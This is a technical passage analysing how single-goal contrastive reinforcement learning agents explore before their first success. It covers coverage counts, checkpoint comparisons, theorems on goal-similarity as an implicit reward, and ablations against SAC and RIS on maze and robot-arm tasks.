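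Partial scores can also mislead. One of the hard tasks is to build a T with one block at the base and two on top, which falls over unless the agent turns the base block by about 45 degrees. An agent that never discovered this held one of the top blocks in place instead, and recorded in its notes that two blocks out of three was the most it could achieve. It had built two-thirds of the structure using a method that could never complete it.

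### Watching saved agents

Liu and colleagues identified the skills described in the previous section by watching how saved checkpoints behaved. This can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to measure, such as punching the lid over.

Its main weakness is that a video of a skill doesn't show how often the agent can perform it. If an arm lifts the block by accident in 2% of episodes, someone who watches 100 episodes has an 87% chance of seeing at least one lift. The observer also decides what to call each movement, and someone who expects to see a push may call a lucky collision a push.

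Few checkpoints come from before the first success. In the bin task, the first success took 9,329 episodes on average. If checkpoints were saved about every 3,300 episodes, as in the peg task, a typical agent had only two before its first success.

Researchers can check an impression from videos by counting. *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) describes simulated foraging agents, some of which received information about how full they were. In videos, the agents with this information often seemed to pause in front of food. The researchers then analysed 100,000 frames and found that these agents spent more than twice as much time stationary as the others. An equivalent check for SGCRL would be to count lifts per 100 episodes at each checkpoint.

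### Counting the positions an object has visited

Liu and colleagues divided the horizontal plane into a grid and, throughout training, counted how many different cells the object had visited so far. The count rose quickly at first and more slowly once the agent could reach the goal reliably. It leveled off sooner on the box and peg tasks, where agents became reliable sooner. On the bin task, it began to level off only near the end of training.

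Tracking the object is more informative than tracking the hand, because random actions are enough to move the hand around. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, express the difference as a pair of equations. If u is the state of the gripper, y the state of the object and a the action, then

yₜ₊₁ = f₀(yₜ) without contact

yₜ₊₁ = f₁(uₜ, yₜ, aₜ) with contact

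The agent can affect the object only by touching it. The object can keep moving after contact, for example by rolling, so a single touch can add several cells to the count. The block's starting position also varies on the bin task, which adds some cells even if the arm never touches the block.

The count leaves out height, so lifting an object straight up doesn't increase it. A clumsy knock raises the count as much as a careful grasp if both move the object to the same number of new cells.

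The slowdown alone doesn't show that the agent's behaviour changed, because a cumulative count of cells in a limited space has to slow down eventually. If each visit landed on one of N cells at random, N visits would cover about 63% of them and another N visits would add only 23%. The timing of the slowdown is better evidence of a change in behaviour, since it matched the timing of success across the three tasks. But three tasks are not many, and the paper gives no curve for an arm that moves at random.

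#### Coverage and direction

A large count doesn't show that exploration was directed, either, because an agent wandering at random would eventually cover a small maze. Directed exploration might cover very little of it.

Bastankhah and colleagues compared SGCRL with PPO+RND, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states, by training both in a maze with four rooms. In a second version, one room had a "noisy TV", an extra number in the observation that changed at random at every step. A third version had an extra dimension that the agent could move along but didn't need. The table gives the share of cells that each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

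| Version of the maze | Number of cells | SGCRL | PPO+RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Noisy TV in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Unneeded extra dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

SGCRL covered more of the plain maze than PPO+RND did, but much less of the other two. In the maze with the noisy TV, SGCRL's low coverage was an advantage, because most of the extra cells PPO+RND visited differed only in a meaningless number. PPO+RND also spent about two to four times as much of each episode in the room with the TV. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which states are worth visiting.

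Researchers still use coverage widely. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) report state-of-the-art coverage as a main result for their exploration method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, though they also argue that a good agent should visit only the states where it has something to learn.

### Comparing episodes from different checkpoints

If an agent tries new things as it trains, episodes from different checkpoints should look different. Liu and colleagues ran one episode from each of the first ten checkpoints on the peg task and plotted the states and actions in two dimensions.

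Two methods reduced the data to two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each point along the top two. t-SNE arranges the points so that those close together in the original data stay close together in the plot. The distance between well-separated groups in a t-SNE plot is a poor guide to how far apart they are in the original data.

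Episodes from checkpoints 2, 3 and 4 tended to lie apart from each other, while those from checkpoints 8, 9 and 10 overlapped more. Checkpoints were 3,300 episodes apart, so the fourth came at about 13,200 episodes and the fifth at about 16,500. The average first success on this task came between them, at 15,895 episodes. The checkpoints with the most varied behaviour therefore came before the average first success, and the three with similar behaviour came well after it.

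However, 15,895 is an average over five agents, and the plots show only one run. The agent in that run could have first succeeded before checkpoint 4, or even before checkpoint 2.

One episode per checkpoint is also weak evidence. The policy is partly random, so two episodes from the same checkpoint would differ too, and the plots don't show by how much. Consecutive states in an episode are similar, so t-SNE would tend to group them together even if the policy had not changed. Plotting several episodes from each checkpoint would show whether episodes differ more between checkpoints than within them.

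Even a clear difference would show only that behaviour had changed, because a policy that drifted from one useless movement to another would also produce separate groups.

### Examining the critic's representations

Two other measures look at what the critic has learned instead of what the arm does. One is how strongly the representation of a state and action responds to a small change in the state. Liu and colleagues took the initial state of the box task and changed one of three numbers by 0.1: the hand's position along one horizontal axis, the lid's position along the same axis, or the lid's height. The sensitivity is the distance between the representations before and after the change,

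‖φ(s₁, a₀) − φ(s₂, a₀)‖

where s₁ is the original state, s₂ the altered one and a₀ a fixed action.

Liu and colleagues chose the three numbers because moving the hand is easy, moving the lid is harder and lifting it is harder still. The representations were more sensitive to the lid's horizontal position early in training and to its height later. They take this as a sign that the method develops its own curriculum, or sequence of increasingly difficult tasks.

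The order fits the skills seen in the videos, but most of the change probably happened after the first success. The graph covers more than 20 checkpoints, and the first success on the box task came so early that probably few or none of them precede it. Sensitivity to height shows only that the critic distinguishes a high lid from a low one, which it could learn from accidental flips, so it doesn't prove that the arm can lift the lid.

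The timing of the other measure is clearer, because Liu and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the first success on the bin task. They calculated the squared length of the goal representation, ‖ψ(s)‖², for many imagined states that placed the gripper and block together at different points across the workspace. The lengths were greater at the wall between the bins and at the bin floor, so a map of them showed the outline of both.

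This is good evidence that the critic had learned something about the layout of the bins before any success, since an untrained network's output would be unlikely to show the wall. The reason for the pattern is less certain. A block can't be inside a solid wall, so the critic never trained on some of these states, and its output there is an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues found that the average length over states from the agent's episodes closely tracked the training loss, which suggests that the lengths partly reflect how well the critic performs its own task. Comparing these maps with maps from an untrained critic and from one trained on random actions would help to explain the pattern.

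Knowing where the wall is would help an agent carry a block over it, but the agent might still be unable to do so. The measure also can't be used with the normalized version of SGCRL, where every representation has length 1.

### What counts as the first success

All of these measures depend on when the first success happened, which depends on how the experimenters define success. BuilderBench's reinforcement learning experiments require each block to be within 2 centimetres of its target, compared with 7 centimetres for the peg. A stricter threshold can delay the first success, so more of an agent's skills can count as "learned before success" even if the agent behaves the same.

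A single success can also be luck. In one experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues used the "first majority success", the first point at which at least three of five evaluation runs reached the goal. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time would have its first success after about 100 episodes on average, but its probability of passing any given majority test would be about 1 in 100,000. Much of the learning after the first success therefore happens before the first majority success. Reporting results for several thresholds and both criteria would show whether a claim about early skills depends on these choices.

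### A stronger test

A more convincing experiment would define its milestones before training starts. On the bin task, they might look like this:

| Milestone | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Contact | The gripper comes within a fixed distance of the block, and the block moves |
| Push | The block ends up at least 5 cm from where it started |
| Lift | The block stays at least 5 cm above the floor for 10 steps |
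| Crossing | The block passes over the wall between the bins |
| Success | The block comes within the threshold distance of its target |

Shen and colleagues use a distance of this kind, between the gripper and the object, to find moments of likely contact in their training data. Fixing the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values, because it prevents researchers from choosing a definition that suits the videos. The list should also allow for different solutions, since the agent that flicked the block into the other bin could cross the wall without meeting the criterion for a lift.

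Evidence of learning would come from how often an agent's checkpoints reached each milestone before its first success, and whether this rate rose during training. Since some skills depend on others, even an agent acting at random would usually reach the easier milestones first, so their order would be weak evidence.

#### Variation between agents

Uncertainty estimates for these rates should account for differences between seeds as well as between episodes. Suppose five agents trained from different seeds each run 100 test episodes and lift the block in 90%, 85%, 80%, 10% and 5% of them. The average is 54%. Treating the 500 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 58%. An interval based on the five agents' averages runs from about 1% to 100%, because two of the five have barely learned to lift. With so few seeds, it would be best to show every agent's result.

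*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this design. Its agents search for food and water and avoid predators in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. The researchers tracked several measures of behaviour over training, including distance travelled, exposure to predators and how often the agents made tools.

Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. They began to travel further and make many more tools after about 20,000 rounds, which by the paper's figures was about 1.3 billion steps into a run of 3 billion. The change was abrupt in several of the measures but only partly visible in the reward curve.

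The study also reduced the need to label behaviour by eye by using an algorithm to sort the agents' movements into three types, based on step lengths and turning angles over seven-step windows. People then interpreted these types as short-, medium- and long-range movement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ran these analyses with learning switched off, in arenas that the agents had not seen in training. Because their agents received rewards throughout, the results show how to measure hidden changes in behaviour, but they do not show that agents learn skills before a first success.

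#### Controls without direction

The same measurements on undirected agents would show how much of each milestone rate is due to chance. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) includes such a baseline for a foraging task, an agent that picked one of nine actions at random. The researchers ran this agent and three others for 100 episodes each, and used a statistical test to confirm that the others did better than chance.

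Liu and colleagues already have most of what they need for such a control. The paper reports only that none of their long runs of random actions succeeded, but those runs could also show how often a randomly moving arm touches, pushes or lifts the object. A second control could use the noise suggested in the previous section, which keeps the hand moving in one direction for many steps. Both controls should have the same episode length and starting positions as SGCRL, and coverage should be counted over the same number of episodes for each.

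Because an SGCRL policy takes a goal as an input, researchers could also test a partial skill directly. They could take a checkpoint from before the first success and give it a goal with the block in the air, then a goal with the block on the floor. If it lifted the block much more often with the first goal, that would be strong evidence that the agent could already lift on command. Liu and colleagues tested trained agents on easier goals, but did not test these early checkpoints.

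## Why the agent explores: the implicit reward in its representations

Liu and colleagues found directed exploration in SGCRL but could not explain it. Bastankhah and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later proposed an explanation. In their account, the critic's values for the unseen goal are wrong before the first success, but the errors help the agent explore. At the start of training, the critic represents every state as similar to the goal. The states the agent visits gradually lose this similarity, so a policy that seeks states represented as similar to the goal keeps leaving familiar ones.

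The explanation rests on two theorems. Theorem 1 identifies what the actor maximizes, and Theorem 2 describes how that quantity changes in states the agent has visited. Real training runs only partly satisfy the assumptions of each theorem, so the experiments matter as much as the proofs.

### Goal similarity as a reward

The goal similarity of a state s is the inner product ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), where g is the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues' version of SGCRL scales every vector to length 1, so goal similarity is the cosine of the angle between ψ(s) and ψ(g). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

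According to Theorem 1, the actor behaves as if it received a reward at each step equal to the goal similarity of the state it is in. Nobody programs this reward, and the algorithm never calculates it as one. It follows from the form of the critic, together with an assumption about what the critic has learned:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

The average on the right runs over the states s_f that follow the pair (s, a), weighted by the occupancy measure ρ(s_f | s, a). The alignment assumption is that the representation of a state and action is this average of the representations of later states. It seems somewhat plausible at first, because the InfoNCE loss pulls φ(s, a) towards the ψ vectors of the states that actually followed.

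The derivation takes four lines. When the goal is g, the actor looks for actions with a high score φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g). Replacing φ(s, a) with the average gives

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = [Σ ρ(s_f | s, a) ψ(s_f)]ᵀ ψ(g)

where the sum runs over all possible future states. The inner product of an average with a fixed vector equals the average of the inner products, so the right-hand side becomes

Σ ρ(s_f | s, a) ψ(s_f)ᵀψ(g)

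Writing out the occupancy measure gives

(1 − γ) Σ Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s_f | s, a) ψ(s_f)ᵀψ(g)

For each step t, the sum over states is now just the expected goal similarity at that step:

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ E[ψ(sₜ)ᵀψ(g) | s, a]

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, this score is the expected return of an agent whose reward at step t is ψ(sₜ)ᵀψ(g). The factor is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest Q-value for this reward.

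Suppose the states in a familiar room have a goal similarity of 0.2 and those in an unfamiliar room 0.9. An action that keeps the agent in the familiar room scores 0.2. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads into the unfamiliar room after 20 steps and keeps the agent there scores 0.77. If getting there takes 100 steps, the action still scores 0.46. The actor can therefore prefer an action for what it leads to much later, which isn't possible when exploration relies on random noise.

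Theorem 1 does not cover the whole algorithm. It leaves out the entropy term, and its Q-value, like the critic's, describes past policies. It also applies to the command s* only if the actor maximizes the score for that goal, and the actor has not trained on that goal before the first success.

### How far the alignment assumption holds

If the representations have length 1, the assumption can hold exactly only if all the futures of a state and action have the same representation. For example, the average of two unit vectors at right angles has length 0.71, but φ(s, a) must have length 1.

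A weaker version is enough for Theorem 1. If the average points in the same direction as φ(s, a) and is shorter by the same factor for every state and action, the ranking of actions doesn't change. But an action with varied consequences tends to have a shorter average than one with predictable consequences. If the factor differs between actions, the action with the highest score may not be the one that leads to the most goal-like states.

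Bastankhah and colleagues prove versions of the assumption in two special cases. In one, the training trajectories share no states, the vectors start in random directions, and the representation has many dimensions. When training converges, each φ(s, a) exactly equals the ψ vector of every future state sampled from its trajectory. Robot data don't fit this case, because the arm starts each episode in a similar position and passes through many of the same states.

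In the other case, the ψ vectors have spread out evenly over all directions and the critic has reached the optimum of its loss. The average future representation is then approximately

(1/d) e^(1/(2d)) φ(s, a)

where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 64, the average points in the same direction as φ(s, a) but is only 1.6% as long. The factor is the same for all actions, so Theorem 1 still holds.

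This second proof also requires the score to equal log Q − log ρ, which unit vectors can only approximate. It therefore applies only to tasks where any single action has a mild effect on the future.

Later research still has to assume that the vectors spread evenly. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) derives a planning method from unit-length representations and lists the even spread as one of its two key assumptions. It supports this assumption with earlier theory about contrastive losses.

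Another problem is that both special cases describe the end of training, but the explanation depends on Theorem 1 holding during exploration, when the vectors are still clustered around the goal's representation and far from evenly spread. This may matter less because Theorem 1 uses the assumption only through the inner product with ψ(g), so it would be enough for φ(s, a) and the average future vector to have the same component in the goal's direction. Neither proof shows that they do while the agent is still exploring.

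Goal similarity is also a poor measure of how hard the goal is to reach. An inner product is symmetric, so a state is as similar to the goal as the goal is to the state, but getting from one state to another is often much easier than getting back. An arm can knock a block off a table with one movement but may be unable to put it back. Park and colleagues raise this problem for methods that compare states with a plain inner product, and add a learned rotation to the formula to solve it. In SGCRL, the critic's φ(s, a) can still reflect which states follow which actions, so the symmetry affects the implicit reward but not the agent's knowledge of how to collect it.

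### Why goal similarity falls in visited states

Theorem 1 would not explain exploration if goal similarity stayed the same, because an agent with a fixed reward would find the most goal-like state it could reach and stay there. Theorem 2 describes how training removes the reward from states the agent has visited without finding the goal.

Let z be the goal's representation. The theorem assumes that every φ and ψ vector begins with the same component c in the direction of z, plus a random part of its own:

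φᵢ = cz + ζᵢ

ψⱼ = cz + κⱼ

Here φᵢ belongs to the ith state-action pair in a batch and ψⱼ to the jth future state. The parts ζᵢ and κⱼ are at right angles to z, so each state's goal similarity is c.

The critic's score for pair i and future state j is then c² + ζᵢᵀκⱼ. InfoNCE depends only on differences between scores, so c², which is the same in every score, cancels out. With c = 0.9, for example, the shared component adds 0.81 to the scores of the correct future and every incorrect one, so it doesn't help the critic tell them apart.

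Each vector must have length 1, so the shared component still leaves less of the vector for distinguishing one state from another. If c is the length of the shared component and r is the squared length of the individual part, then c² + r = 1. At c = 0.9, r is only 0.19.

An update to φᵢ adds a small multiple of

ψᵢ − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ψⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the critic assigns to the match between pair i and future state j. The component of this expression along z is c − c = 0, so the update itself leaves c alone. But it adds to the individual part of φᵢ and usually makes the whole vector longer. The algorithm then scales the vector back to length 1, which shrinks all of its components, including c.

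Two formulas describe the process. Let α = ζᵢᵀκᵢ, which measures how well the individual parts of a matching pair agree. Let η be the step size and p the probability that the critic gives to the right answer. After each update,

c′ = c / √(1 + 2η(1 − p)α)

α′ = (α + 2η(1 − p)r) / (1 + 2η(1 − p)α)

with r = 1 − c². In a batch of 256, p never rises much above 1% in this setting, so 1 − p is close to 1. If η is 0.1, then 2η(1 − p) is about 0.2.

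Suppose that c starts at 0.9 and α at 0. The first update leaves c at 0.9, because α is zero, but it raises α to 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.038. The second divides c by √(1 + 0.2 × 0.038), which gives 0.897, and raises α to 0.075. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Updates | Goal similarity c | Agreement of matching pairs α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
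| 20 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

Goal similarity falls slowly at first because the vectors in matching pairs are barely aligned. As they align, each update lengthens the vectors more and the scaling reduces c more. With a step size of 0.01, the same decline would take roughly ten times as many updates.

By the theorem, this continues until c reaches zero. At that point, the representation of each state-action pair equals that of its future state, and the representations of different pairs are at right angles. The proof requires many dimensions, large batches and small steps, and the result holds with high probability over the random starting vectors.

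#### Where the proof stops applying

The theorem treats z as fixed. This is accurate for a tabular agent, which stores a separate vector for each state. The goal never appears in the data before the first success, so nothing updates the goal's vector until then. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so training on other states changes the goal's representation too.

The proof also depends on scaling the vectors to length 1. Without that step, the update has no component along z and c never changes. Liu and colleagues trained their agents with unnormalized vectors, so Theorem 2 alone can't explain the agents' exploration.

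Another assumption is that every vector in the data has the same c. This fails as soon as the agent enters a new area. In the four-room maze, for example, the tabular agent starts in the bottom-left room. By the time it reaches another room, the states in the first room have lost much of their goal similarity, while those in the new room still have nearly all of theirs.

This invalidates the proof but probably strengthens the effect. When the values of c differ, an update changes a vector's component along z in proportion to the difference between its matching vector's component and a weighted average of these components over the batch. Suppose half of the states in a batch come from the old room, with c = 0.2, and half from the new room, with c = 0.9. The average is about 0.55, so the update pushes the old room's vectors further from the goal and the new room's vectors closer to it. Bastankhah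 and colleagues describe the push on the old rooms and observe it in their experiments, but they don't prove that it always occurs. The push doesn't depend on normalization, so it might also occur in the original algorithm.

### How falling similarity produces new behaviour

The theorems describe exploration only when taken together. If the agent stores its vectors in a table, a state it has never visited keeps its original goal similarity of 0.9, while the similarity of familiar states falls towards zero. Under Theorem 1, the actor then prefers actions that lead away from the familiar states. Once the agent has spent enough time in the new area, that area's similarity falls too, and the agent moves on. At the beginning, all states are about equally similar to the goal, so the implicit reward hardly favours one direction over another.

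Theorem 1 by itself explains why the agent heads for states it has rarely visited, but not how it reaches new ones. The average in the alignment assumption covers future states from the replay buffer, which contains only states the agent has already reached. Among these, the rarely visited ones still have high goal similarity. From there, the randomness of the policy and the network's predictions about unfamiliar actions could take the agent to new states.

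With a neural network, a fall in similarity at one position should also lower the similarity at nearby positions that the agent hasn't visited. The agent then doesn't have to check every point in a continuous space, but an unexplored area could become less attractive if it resembles a familiar one.

The same reasoning could explain the partial skills on the robot tasks. At the start of training on the bin task, nearly every episode contains states in which the hand has moved but the block has not. Those states should lose their similarity to the goal first. States in which the block has moved are rarer, so they should stay similar to the goal for longer, and states with the block in the air are rarer still. The agent would then have an incentive to push the block once moving the hand no longer led to new states, and later to lift it.

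This would also account for the apparent play. Punching the lid over produces states the agent has seldom seen, so it can raise the implicit reward even though it doesn't help close the box. However, neither theorem involves objects or skills, and Bastankhah and colleagues did not measure goal similarity before and after an agent learned to push or lift. The explanation fits the order in which the skills appeared, but it has not been tested at the level of individual skills.

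### After the agent finds the goal

Once an episode reaches the goal, the representations of states along the way become more similar to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues describe the increase as slight, but it reverses the earlier decline and gives the agent a reason to return to states it has visited.

The reversal makes sense given how the critic is trained. The goal can now be the true future state for a state-action pair, so the loss pulls φ(s, a) towards ψ(s*) for the actions that led there. The loss also pulls the ψ vectors of other states that followed those actions towards φ(s, a), which brings them closer to ψ(s*).

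No theorem covers this phase. Theorem 2 assumes that the goal's vector is fixed and absent from the data, and neither is true after the first success. There is experimental evidence that the agent switches from exploring to returning, but no proof of when it will switch or how reliably.

### Do visits lower goal similarity?

According to Theorem 2, a state's similarity to the goal falls because the agent visits it. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this prediction in several settings, some with a tabular agent instead of a neural network.

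One setting was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, it has 27 possible arrangements. The researchers tracked the correlation between how often the tabular agent visited each arrangement and how similar that arrangement was to the goal.

The correlation started high but became negative as training continued without success, so the most visited arrangements were now the least similar to the goal. It became positive again after the agent reached the goal. The researchers found the same pattern with four and five disks.

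A correlation can't show which quantity affects the other, and here the effect should run both ways. Visits should lower similarity, but high similarity should also attract visits, which may be why the correlation was high at the start. The negative correlation suggests that, before success, the effect of visits became the stronger of the two. The positive correlation afterwards is harder to interpret, because an agent that has learned to solve the puzzle will repeatedly visit the arrangements along its solution whether or not high similarity attracts it to them.

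In one experiment, the researchers gave the tabular agent an imaginary goal in the four-room maze. The goal was a random vector z that did not match the representation of any position in the maze, so the agent could not reach it however much it explored.

The states' vectors started close to z and drifted over training until they were at right angles to it. Vectors for states in the same room stayed close together. Those for the room the agent visited first moved away from z earliest, and those for the top-right room, which it reached last, moved away latest. The final vectors match the predicted end state even though the agent entered the rooms at different times, which violated the theorem's assumption of a symmetric start.

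In both of these experiments the agent chose where to go, so its preferences could have influenced the result. To rule this out, the researchers tested the standard neural-network version of SGCRL on fixed data in which every trajectory moved in one compass direction. Goal similarity was high everywhere at first, then fell along the paths the trajectories followed most often.

This is the most direct evidence that visiting a state lowers its similarity to the goal in a neural network, because the agent's preferences did not influence which data was used. It also supports the assumption, which might otherwise seem arbitrary, that untrained representations start out similar to the goal.

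### Does goal similarity direct the agent?

Even if visits lower goal similarity, that similarity might not affect where the agent goes. To test whether it does, Bastankhah and colleagues changed the agent's situation or its representations and watched where it went.

In the first test, the agent started closer to the goal than usual at several checkpoints during training. It headed for the nearest region with high goal similarity, even when a shorter path led to the goal. An agent that knew where the goal was would have taken the shorter path. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on which states the critic represented as goal-like, and not only on where the goal was.

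#### A patch that looks like the goal

In the four-room maze, the researchers then fixed the representations of a small patch in the top-right room to be identical to the goal's. The patch's goal similarity therefore stayed at 1 throughout training, no matter how often the agent visited it.

The agent went to the top-right room much more often than an agent without the patch. It often detoured into the patch even in episodes where it later reached the true goal. Theorem 1 predicts this, since time in the patch earns as much implicit reward as time at the goal. Because the researchers changed the representations directly, the experiment gives much better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation in the Tower of Hanoi.

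The agent could waste much of its time in a useless state if the network happened to give that state nearly the same representation as the goal and training failed to correct it.

#### Unvisited patches that do not look like the goal

Another experiment separates goal similarity from novelty. In most of these tests, the unfamiliar states are also the ones most similar to the goal, so an agent that simply preferred new places would behave in much the same way.

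The researchers therefore gave two small patches, one in the top-left room and one in the bottom-right, starting vectors at right angles to that of the imaginary goal z, so their goal similarity was zero. The other states started with vectors close to the goal's. The patches were as new to the agent as their surroundings.

After 9,000 episodes, the tabular agent was still avoiding both patches while exploring the areas around them. An agent with a bonus for unfamiliar states would have had a reason to enter them. SGCRL seeks new states only as long as they look like the goal, and it can leave part of its environment unexplored if the initial representations there point in the wrong direction.

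#### A room that looks like the opposite of the goal

In a continuous version of the four-room maze, the researchers also gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's representation, so that its goal similarity was −1. Under Theorem 1, the agent's implicit reward for each step in that room is the negative of its reward for a step at the goal.

The agent avoided the room both during training and in later tests, and it found other routes to the goal. The result was similar whether the researchers changed the top-right or the bottom-left room. A value of −1 is more extreme than training should produce, because under the theory similarity falls only to about zero. The experiment therefore shows how strongly an artificial change can control the agent, but it is weaker evidence about the agent's ordinary behaviour than the experiment with the two patches.

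The result offers a way to explore safely around known dangers without designing a penalty, but someone has to identify the dangerous states beforehand. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent learn about danger from a one-bit signal that an episode has ended in failure. They show that standard contrastive RL overrates actions that soon lead to failure, because it samples only the states before the failure and ignores how few there are. Their method corrects the critic's loss and adds the logarithm of an estimated survival probability to each action's score.

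#### Two goals at once

If goal similarity acts as a reward, it should also be possible to combine the rewards for several goals. For two goals g₁ and g₂ with weights w₁ and w₂,

ψ(s)ᵀ[w₁ψ(g₁) + w₂ψ(g₂)] = w₁ψ(s)ᵀψ(g₁) + w₂ψ(s)ᵀψ(g₂)

A single vector can therefore represent a weighted sum of two rewards. Bastankhah and colleagues tried this with the tabular agent, giving equal weight to two goals in the top-right room and scaling the combined vector to length 1.

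Similarity to the combined vector started high in most of the maze, fell where the agent explored, and eventually stayed high only around the two goals. Across six seeds, the agent reached the two goals about equally often and visited both in many episodes. When the agent had only the right-hand goal, its path did not pass through the left-hand one, so its visits to the left-hand goal were not just stops on the way to the right-hand one.

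### Goal similarity in the bin task

Most of these experiments used small mazes and puzzles. To see whether the pattern also appears in robot manipulation, Bastankhah and colleagues mapped goal similarity on the bin task at a series of checkpoints for each of several seeds. Each map shows a horizontal slice through the workspace, with the path of the robot's hand over five episodes drawn on top.

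Early in training, the hand moved towards regions with high goal similarity. Those regions then lost their similarity, and at later checkpoints the hand went elsewhere. The same cycle occurred in the maze, and here it occurs in a task where the standard algorithm learns to grasp and lift before it succeeds.

The evidence is weaker than in the maze because the researchers only observed the robot agent and did not change its representations. The maps also show only the hand's position. States in the bin task include the block's position too, so the maps can't show whether a pushed or lifted block is represented as more similar to the goal than a block at rest. A stronger test would be to give states with the block in the air the goal's representation. If the agent then learned to lift the block sooner or lifted it more often, goal similarity would be a likely cause of the skill.

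### Goals that the agent can never reach

An unreachable goal is a useful test because the agent never finds a successful path to return to. If falling similarity drives exploration, the agent should keep moving to new areas until none are left.

The tabular agent with the imaginary goal explored widely and eventually covered the whole maze. By then, the goal similarity of every state had fallen to about zero, and the agent wandered at random from then on. This follows directly from the theory, since no direction is better than any other when the implicit reward is the same everywhere.

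Liu and colleagues had earlier obtained a different result with a neural-network agent. When they commanded a goal that was impossible to reach in a maze, the agent appeared to head towards it and then got stuck, leaving a fair part of the maze unexplored. They still considered impossible goals a plausible way to encourage exploration when no real goal is available, but expected that better ways exist.

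On the simplest reading of Theorem 2, the agent should not have stayed stuck, because the longer it remained in one place, the less that place should have resembled the goal. It may have stayed stuck because a neural network gives similar representations to similar inputs. If the impossible goal was a position just beyond a wall, the nearest reachable position would have almost the same coordinates. Training that moved one position's representation would tend to move the other's too, so the two could stay similar however long the agent remained there. The tabular agent's random vector was not tied to a reachable position in this way.

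The two experiments also differed in other ways that could have mattered. Liu and colleagues did not normalize their vectors, and they trained an actor to choose actions, while the tabular agent knew where each action would lead and chose among the resulting states by their similarity to the goal. Testing a neural-network agent with a random goal vector, with and without normalization, would help show whether the agent got stuck because of the kind of goal or because of the algorithm.

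## Which parts of the algorithm the exploration depends on

If falling goal similarity drives SGCRL's exploration, removing a part of the algorithm that this process needs should stop the agent from exploring well. Both studies of SGCRL include such tests, which replace the learning rule, the critic, the source of the data or the starting representations. Some tests changed several things at once, which makes their results less clear.

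### Other learning rules with the same goal

Liu and colleagues gave the same single hard goal to four other agents. Three of them used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. SAC's actor resembles SGCRL's, including the entropy term, but its critic learns from rewards. It estimates Q by adding the reward for one step to its own estimate for the next state, much as Q-learning does.

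The other agent used reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals (RIS). In RIS, a second policy proposes a subgoal about halfway to the goal, and the main policy learns to reach both the subgoal and the goal.

| Agent | What it received besides the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGCRL | Nothing | Learned all four tasks |
| SAC, sparse reward | A reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere | Rarely reached the goal |
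| SAC, sparse reward and hindsight relabelling | The same reward, recomputed for achieved goals | Rarely reached the goal |
| SAC, dense reward | Distance to the goal in the maze, the benchmark's own reward on the arm tasks | Rarely reached the goal |
| RIS | A distance threshold and automatic subgoals | Reached the goal in the maze, rarely on the arm tasks |

SAC failed with a sparse reward, as the standard account predicts. The result with hindsight relabelling is more informative because the agent also learned from the states it reached in failed episodes. Learning from failures is therefore not enough to produce SGCRL's exploration.

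This fits what Andrychowicz and colleagues found with hindsight relabelling. At first they could not train an agent to pick up a box and hold it in the air, so they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that the agent could learn without this help if the commanded goal was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. An agent with only one commanded goal has neither the easier starting positions nor the varied goals.

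The failure with a dense reward is more surprising, because earlier researchers had solved the arm tasks with dense rewards. Liu and colleagues checked their implementation by plotting SAC's reward, which rose during training. The agent was therefore learning something, but it could have been collecting partial reward, for example by keeping its hand near the object. A reward based on straight-line distance would also be misleading in the spiral maze, because the route sometimes leads away from the goal.

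SAC used the same batch size, learning rate, discount factor and network size as SGCRL, and other settings might have suited it better. RIS had a replay buffer of 100,000 transitions, a tenth the size of SGCRL's. On the arm tasks, that buffer holds only about 800 episodes, while SGCRL took thousands to reach its first success. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SGCRL is better than a well-tuned alternative, but better evidence that commanding one hard goal doesn't make an agent explore well with every learning rule.

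It also doesn't show which part of SGCRL causes the difference. SAC's critic differs from SGCRL's in both what it learns from and how it is structured. SAC normally uses a monolithic critic, a single network that takes all the inputs together and outputs one score.

### Replacing the inner-product critic

To test the critic's structure, Liu and colleagues kept the contrastive training but replaced φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s_f) with a monolithic critic. They ran this version on the bin and box tasks, with either one hard goal or the human-chosen range of goals.

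With the monolithic critic, commanding a single goal no longer helped, and agents given one goal did worse than agents given a range of goals. This might explain the earlier advice to command many goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues' critics also took the state, action and goal as inputs to one network, and the advice may have been right for critics of that kind.

The result also fits the goal-similarity explanation. A monolithic critic has no separate vector for each state, so it has no goal similarity in the sense of Theorem 1, and the theorem's derivation doesn't apply to it.

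However, the monolithic agents trained on batches of 32 examples instead of 256, because training with larger batches ran out of memory. A monolithic critic has to process each combination in a batch separately, and there are 65,536 combinations in a batch of 256, compared with 1,024 in a batch of 32.

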